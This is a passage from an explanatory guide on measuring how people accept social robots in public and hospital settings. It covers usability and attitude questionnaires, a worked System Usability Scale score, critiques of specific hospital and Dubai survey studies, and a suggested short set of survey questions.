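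The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale can be given to people before they meet the robot, which helps separate a general dislike of robots from a reaction to a particular one. *When Even a Robot Tutor Zooms* cites research linking such attitudes to behaviour. In one study, people with more negative attitudes looked less at a robot's face and more at its hands. In another, people with more negative attitudes who were also prone to anxiety stayed farther from a robot that approached them.

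The Acceptability E-Scale comes from cancer care, where researchers used it to evaluate computerised questionnaires for patients. It has six items, each scored from 1 to 5, so the lowest possible total is 6. The Broca Hospital robot's ratings averaged 2.1 per item before its upgrade and 3.5 after.

The Godspeed questionnaire is popular. Weiss and Bartneck (2015), in *Meta Analysis Of The Usage Of The Godspeed Questionnaire Series*, counted more than 160 citations by October 2014. But the questionnaire's "perceived safety" score is easy to misread. People rate how anxious or relaxed they feel, so a robot that could hurt them can still score high if they feel at ease around it.

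Researchers also dispute whether Godspeed measures five separate things. Later studies found that its scores for seeming humanlike and seeming alive are so closely correlated that they may reflect a single impression. The HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) describes an 18-item alternative with three parts, including discomfort, which is particularly relevant to hospitals.

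The HRI Scale Database rates how thoroughly researchers developed each questionnaire. Its entry *Godspeed scale* (2024) gives that questionnaire 23 percent, partly because the original paper did not explain how the items were chosen. Ratings for trust questionnaires range from 23 to 85 percent.

A questionnaire with a low rating can still be reliable. HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) also rates the System Usability Scale at 23 percent, because the original paper reported no tests of reliability or validity. Later research has found the scale highly reliable.

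### Scoring a usability form

The System Usability Scale has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive and score the rating minus 1, while the even-numbered ones are negative and score 5 minus the rating. The final score is the sum of these ten results multiplied by 2.5.

Suppose a traveller fills in the form after asking an airport robot for directions:

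| Statement, in paraphrase | Answer | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 2 | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| 2. It is needlessly complicated | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 1 | 5 − 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 3 | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 3 | 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 5 − 1 | 4 |
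| 8. It is awkward to use | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 1 | 5 − 1 | 4 |

The points add up to 29, so the score is 29 × 2.5 = 72.5. This is not a percentage. In a large collection of usability studies, mostly of software and websites, the average score is about 68, and about half of the products score higher. The robot at Broca scored 60.4 after its upgrade, which falls between the 15th and 34th percentiles on a common grading scale based on these studies.

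The first statement is a poor fit for an airport robot, because a traveller who found the robot excellent may still have no reason to use it often. The operator can drop this statement and multiply the remaining sum by 100/36 instead of 2.5. In the example, that gives 28 × 100/36 = 77.8. In an analysis of more than 9,000 forms, leaving out any one statement changed the average score by less than a point, but the change may be larger for a robot that most people meet only once. The operator should use the same version throughout a pilot.

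John Brooke, who devised the System Usability Scale (SUS), defined usability as including effectiveness, or whether people can complete their tasks. But all ten statements on the scale measure opinions, so a traveller can give the robot a high score and then walk to the wrong gate. *Revitalizing SUS, the System Usability Scale* quotes Brooke as advising that people fill in the form after using a system but before discussing it. A handler who first explains why the robot misheard a question may therefore affect the score.

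Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the 95 percent margin of error for an average is about 17 points with 8 people, 9 with 20 and 4 with 100.

*Evaluating the Use of a Robot in a Hematological Intensive Care Unit* (Falcone, D'Onofrio and colleagues, 2023) reports an average usability score above 70 from eight Italian patients who used a wheeled robot. It also reports high acceptability on the Almere questionnaire, although two of the eight had no interest in a second session.

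Falcone and colleagues added up the answers in each part of that questionnaire, which makes the results easy to misjudge. They call a score of 12.25 for "social presence", the feeling of being with someone, high. If they used the standard five items, scores can range from 5 to 25, so 12.25 is below the midpoint of 15. They call trust low at 6.37, but with the standard two items that is slightly above the midpoint of 6. Reporting the average per item would avoid such mistakes.

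### What 98 percent enjoyment means

*A Robot-Mediated Activity Using the Nao Robot to Promote COVID-19 Precautionary Measures* (Blavette, Rigaud and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the most favourable results from a hospital. Between July and December 2020, a Nao robot gave demonstrations of about five minutes at two French geriatric hospitals, showing people how to protect themselves from infection. It explained five precautions with gestures, such as coughing into its elbow.

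| | 45 patients | 39 companions | 40 professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed the activity | 98% | 97% | – |
| Would do an activity with Nao again | 81% | 77% | – |
| Understood it, or thought older people could | 83% | 97% | 90% |
| Said they had learned something | 66% | 46% | – |
| Found the length appropriate | 93% | 97% | 20% thought it could be too long |

If the same patients answered both questions, at least 17 percent enjoyed the activity but were not willing to repeat it. The yes-or-no answers also do not distinguish patients who found it mildly pleasant from those who loved it. One patient wanted to see Nao again "not necessarily to do an activity, but just to greet it", which reflects affection for the robot more than demand for a service.

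All the participants had volunteered, and one researcher led the session while another controlled the robot and improvised its replies. The team had planned for Nao to converse on its own, but it could not understand people's speech during a test in the noisy waiting room. The percentages therefore describe reactions to a short performance supported by two researchers, not to a robot that patients use by themselves.

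The study has a strength that many others lack, because the researchers set no exclusion criteria and the patients' average age was 81.6. This makes it good evidence that very old people can enjoy meeting a small humanoid robot. The researchers did not compare the robot with a nurse or a leaflet, so the study cannot show that patients learned more from the robot than they would have from either.

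Reactions were less uniform when University of Canberra researchers connected a Pepper robot to ChatGPT and placed it at an innovation festival. They watched people interact with the robot and reviewed their feedback, according to OODA Loop's *Debut of LLM-enabled humanoid robot at event met with mixed reviews*, which summarises their paper in *Scientific Reports*. Festival visitors who choose to talk to a robot are probably keener on new technology than most people, so their mixed reactions suggest that operators shouldn't expect a language model to win everyone over.

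*Human-Like Embodied AI Interviewer* (2024) describes the android ERICA interviewing people at an international conference, a similarly friendly setting. Of 42 participants, 29 described the conversation as enjoyable and engaging. Two gave critical feedback, including that the fixed questions felt repetitive. In informal conversations afterwards, some people preferred ERICA and others preferred the less humanlike Teleco.

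### The robot receptionist in Ancona

A larger hospital study is under way in Ancona, Italy. *Evaluating a Social Robot Reception Service in an Italian Geriatric Hospital* (Amabili, Sgolastra and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to enrol 200 people aged 65 or over and have each ask either Nao or Pepper the way to a department. The researchers scheduled data collection for 2025 and plan to publish the results in 2027.

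The main measure is a satisfaction questionnaire, in which participants rate things such as the robot's courtesy and the clarity of its information from 1 to 7. Participants also complete the System Usability Scale and the Godspeed questionnaire, and software estimates their emotions from video of their faces. The study does not measure how long people take to reach the department or whether they get lost.

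Amabili and colleagues hypothesise that robots can improve a hospital's reception service. In their protocol, a researcher invites each person into a closed booth at the entrance, where they meet the robot alone, and suggests touching its head to begin. The booth keeps bystanders out of the video, but it also removes the noise and the queue. The protocol includes no group that uses the ordinary reception desk, so even very high ratings would not show that the robots did better than a receptionist.

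The protocol sets three success criteria in advance: at least 70 percent of the eligible people approached must agree to take part, at least 70 percent of participants must complete the session, and at least 80 percent must provide complete questionnaires. These criteria can show whether a larger trial is practical, but the study could meet all three even if participants rated the robots poorly.

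### Surveys about imagined robots

Surveys can include people who would never volunteer to meet a robot, but most respondents have to imagine one. Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Cybernetic Avatars in the service sector*, surveyed 1,001 Dubai residents between December 2024 and February 2025. They asked people to picture an ideal future society for Dubai and say whether it would permit robot avatars in various places. Robot avatars can work on their own or under a person's remote control.

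| Place | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping malls | 74.5% | 16.3% | 9.2% |
| Airports | 69.6% | 19.6% | 10.8% |
| Schools | 39.4% | 33.0% | 27.6% |
| Hospitals and clinics | 37.4% | 34.3% | 28.3% |
| Dental clinics | 31.6% | 33.1% | 35.3% |

Dubai Future Foundation's *Social Robots and Society* (2026) presents these findings as high overall acceptance. It mentions more caution about healthcare, but its list of key results includes the figures for malls, hotels and airports and omits the one for hospitals. More people still agreed than disagreed with using robots in hospitals. Dental clinics were the only place in the survey with more opponents than supporters.

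The question asked about an ideal future society, where robots presumably work properly. It did not mention wrong answers, costs or lost jobs, and respondents knew that a person could take control of the robot. Support might be lower for a robot that relies only on a language model. The differences between places are more informative than the percentages themselves, because the same people answered the same question about each place.

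The sample came from a market research panel whose members earned points for answering in English. The researchers set quotas to represent six groups of nationalities about equally, so the sample does not reflect Dubai's population. South Asians, for example, made up 17 percent of respondents but are nearly 60 percent of the population of the United Arab Emirates.

This probably matters little for the general question about physical robots in customer service, because South Asians' agreement was 67.1 percent, almost the same as the whole sample's 67.3 percent. A bigger concern is who joins online panels, since about 85 percent of respondents already had a fairly or very positive view of robots.

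Dubai Future Foundation also describes a trial in two malls with the mall company Majid Al Futtaim, in which robots helped visitors find products and shops. Visitors rated the robots very highly for usefulness, enjoyment and safety, but the report gives no scores or number of participants. The foundation's own laboratory ran the trial, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

A 2020 review by Stanislava Naneva and colleagues combined 97 studies with more than 13,000 participants, converting the results to a common scale from −1 to 1. On the whole, people had positive attitudes to social robots and were willing to interact with them. Pooling studies reduces the influence of any one unusual sample, but if most studies recruit people who are interested in robots, the combined result will have the same bias. The review also predates robots that run on today's language models.

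### From a good rating to later use

People may rate a robot kindly out of politeness, especially when the person who programmed it is collecting the ratings. In experiments published in 1999, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people were polite even to computers, rating a computer more favourably when it asked about its own performance than when another computer or a paper form did. A robot should therefore not ask visitors how well it has done, even though that would be the cheapest way to collect ratings.

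Stated intentions are somewhat related to later use. Heerink and colleagues tested the Almere model with older people in care facilities and at home, and followed some of them over time. The model accounted for 59 to 79 percent of the variation in people's intention to use a robot or screen character, and 49 to 59 percent in actual use. A traveller who says she would use an airport robot again may not be back for a year, so her answer is much harder to check.

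People in Japan view robots favourably, but care robots are not widely used there. According to the Dubai Future Foundation, a survey in December 2019 found broad acceptance of communication robots across age groups and genders. Yet in a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 eldercare institutions, only about 10 percent had introduced any care robot, and a 2021 study found that 2 percent of home caregivers had used one.

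The people who approved of robots were not necessarily the ones deciding whether to buy them, so comparing approval with use doesn't directly test whether individuals do what they say. The Dubai Future Foundation attributes the low use of robots partly to technical limits and insufficient training.

People can rate a robot well and still prefer a human, so asking only whether they like the robot can miss their preference. *User Experiences With a Social Robot for Cardiometabolic Risk Assessment* describes interviews in Uppsala, Sweden, with people who had answered a robot's questions about their risk of heart disease and diabetes. Some thought the robot worked faster and more precisely than a person, but most would have preferred a human.

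### Bystanders and staff

Asking bystanders in a questionnaire whether they intend to use the robot makes little sense. In 2021, Anna Abrams and colleagues proposed the term "existence acceptance" for people's willingness to have a robot around, whether or not they will ever use it. They were studying delivery robots, but the idea applies equally to a robot in a waiting room. The Dubai question about permitting robots in various places is closer to existence acceptance than to willingness to use a robot.

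Surveying only the people who use a robot can hide dislike among those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people a day pass through a hospital lobby and 50 use its robot. If 48 of those 50 are glad to have it there, approval among users is 96 percent. But if 10 percent of the other 950 are uncomfortable with it, that is 95 people, about twice the number of satisfied users.

Bystanders may object to things that users do not notice or mind. Someone waiting for test results may hear the same cheerful greeting 40 times, and a person who dislikes cameras may have to pass the robot's to reach the lift. An interviewer can ask people on their way out how they felt about having the robot there. If the interviewer stands well away from the robot, it is easier to find people who avoided it, and they can speak more frankly.

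Staff, who deal with the robot's failures and may fear for their jobs, have another view. Their answers should be anonymous and not go to the manager who bought the robot. If only eight people work at the desk, a percentage means little, and talking to each of them will show more.

Staff opinions are also an imperfect substitute for those of patients. In the French study, 20 percent of professionals thought the Nao activity could be too long for older people, but 93 percent of patients found the length appropriate. The professionals may have been thinking of patients with more severe cognitive impairment. Of the 33 professionals who answered a question about the robot's usefulness, 32 thought it could help pass on health information, but a hospital cannot infer from this that they wanted to run the sessions themselves.

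### Age, culture and disability

Older people as a group do not seem to dislike social robots. In the French study, patients and their companions, who were almost 19 years younger on average, enjoyed Nao equally. But the patients were less likely to say they had understood it, and five of the 20 people the researchers filmed asked for something to be repeated. Older visitors may therefore like a robot without being able to follow what it says.

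Age can also affect what people want to discuss. *What Do I Say?* analysed conversations with Keirzo, a drumming and rapping robot, at a festival in Parramatta, Australia, in 2023. Children were curious and playful, while adults asked more about technology and society. A survey in a family mall should therefore include children, with simpler wording and a parent's permission.

In Dubai, cultural background was more closely related to which robots people liked than to whether they accepted robots at all. Agreement with physical robots in customer service ranged only from 63 percent among Westerners to 74 percent among Emiratis, and no group differed significantly from the whole sample. The gaps were much larger for particular designs:

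| Appearance | Whole sample | Groups that differed most |
|---|---|---|
| Android | 50.4% | Emirati 69.4%, "Other Asia" 33.3% |
| Cartoonish | 53.3% | "Other Asia" 68.4%, Western 40.4% |
| Clearly robotic but strongly humanlike | 61.1% | No significant differences |

These results are a poor basis for generalizing about nationalities. The "Other Asia" group combined people from countries as different as the Philippines, Japan and Kazakhstan, and all the respondents had either grown up in or chosen to live in the same international city. Respondents also saw only two still pictures of each design. For an airport with visitors from many countries, the most useful finding is that the clearly robotic humanoid had the highest overall support, with no significant differences between groups.

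Men accepted androids more readily than women did. Some people rejected them for reasons a better-made face would not remove, such as lost jobs or a religious objection to imitating humans. Others found them eerie, and one said, "I have a feeling that I am talking with a dead person." Given what happened in Nanjing, a hospital would do well to show patients the actual android before buying it.

Experience with robots may explain some apparent differences between groups. The Dubai Future Foundation cites a large European survey in which people who had used robots were more positive about healthcare robots. The foundation suggests that exposure might reduce fear, but people who already like robots may be more likely to seek them out.

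There is less evidence on disability because studies often leave disabled people out. Amabili and colleagues exclude anyone with cognitive impairment or significant sight or hearing loss, even though such people are common in a geriatric hospital and may need the most help finding their way. In the French study, researchers stopped the session for two people with major cognitive disorders who did not seem to understand it.

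Excluding people who cannot use a robot from a study can make the robot look more acceptable than it is. If 20 of 100 patients cannot hear the robot well enough to take part, and 80 percent of the other 80 are satisfied, the published satisfaction rate is 80 percent, but the robot has satisfied only 64 of the 100 patients.

The questionnaire can exclude people too. Forty-one statements are too many for someone who is tired or in pain, and the negative statements in the System Usability Scale can confuse people who are not reading in their first language. The French team used yes-or-no questions for its mixed group of patients, which gave less detail but let more people answer. An operator can also offer large print, read the questions aloud, and record whether a companion helped with the answers.

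### A short set of questions

Most operators need to ask only a few questions. Few visitors catching a flight will fill in three questionnaires, and those who do are probably not typical.

| Question or measure | Whom to ask | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Did you get what you needed? | Users | Finding failures that the log does not show |
| Next time, would you rather ask the robot, a screen or an employee? | Users | Comparing the robot with the alternatives |
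| Will you check the answer before acting on it? | Users | Detecting overtrust |
| How comfortable are you with having the robot here? (1 to 5) | Users, bystanders, staff | Acceptance of its presence |
| What should we change? | Everyone | Finding problems nobody thought to ask about |
| System Usability Scale | About 100 users who have time | Comparing versions of the robot |

The question about whether people would check the robot's answers needs careful interpretation, because more trust is not always better. If a robot gives wrong gate numbers and nearly everyone plans to act on them without looking at a board, their trust is dangerous. Observers should also watch whether people actually look at a board.

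Open-ended questions can correct a misreading of the scores. *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* argues for using more of them in robot research. Of 65 people who had met a Pepper robot, 33 described it as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain, but only 16 said they felt connected or attached to it. A high score for seeming humanlike would not have shown how few people reported feeling attached.

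The Godspeed questionnaire or the Robotic Social Attributes Scale is worth adding only if the operator is choosing the robot's face, voice or body. The full Almere questionnaire suits a hospital or care home where the same older people will meet the robot repeatedly. The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale is mainly for researchers who want to know what people thought of robots before meeting this one.

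The interviewer should approach people at a fixed interval, such as every tenth person, rather than choosing whoever looks friendly. Recording refusals is just as important. If the interviewer approaches 200 people, 60 answer and 54 of those are comfortable with the robot, the result is 90 percent. Depending on what the other 140 think, the true share among the 200 could be anywhere from 27 to 97 percent. Asking people who refuse the full interview a single question would narrow that range.

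The operator can ask people the same questions before the robot arrives, in its first month and after three months, when the novelty has had time to fade. The first survey should also cover the existing service, since people may be just as happy with the current receptionist.
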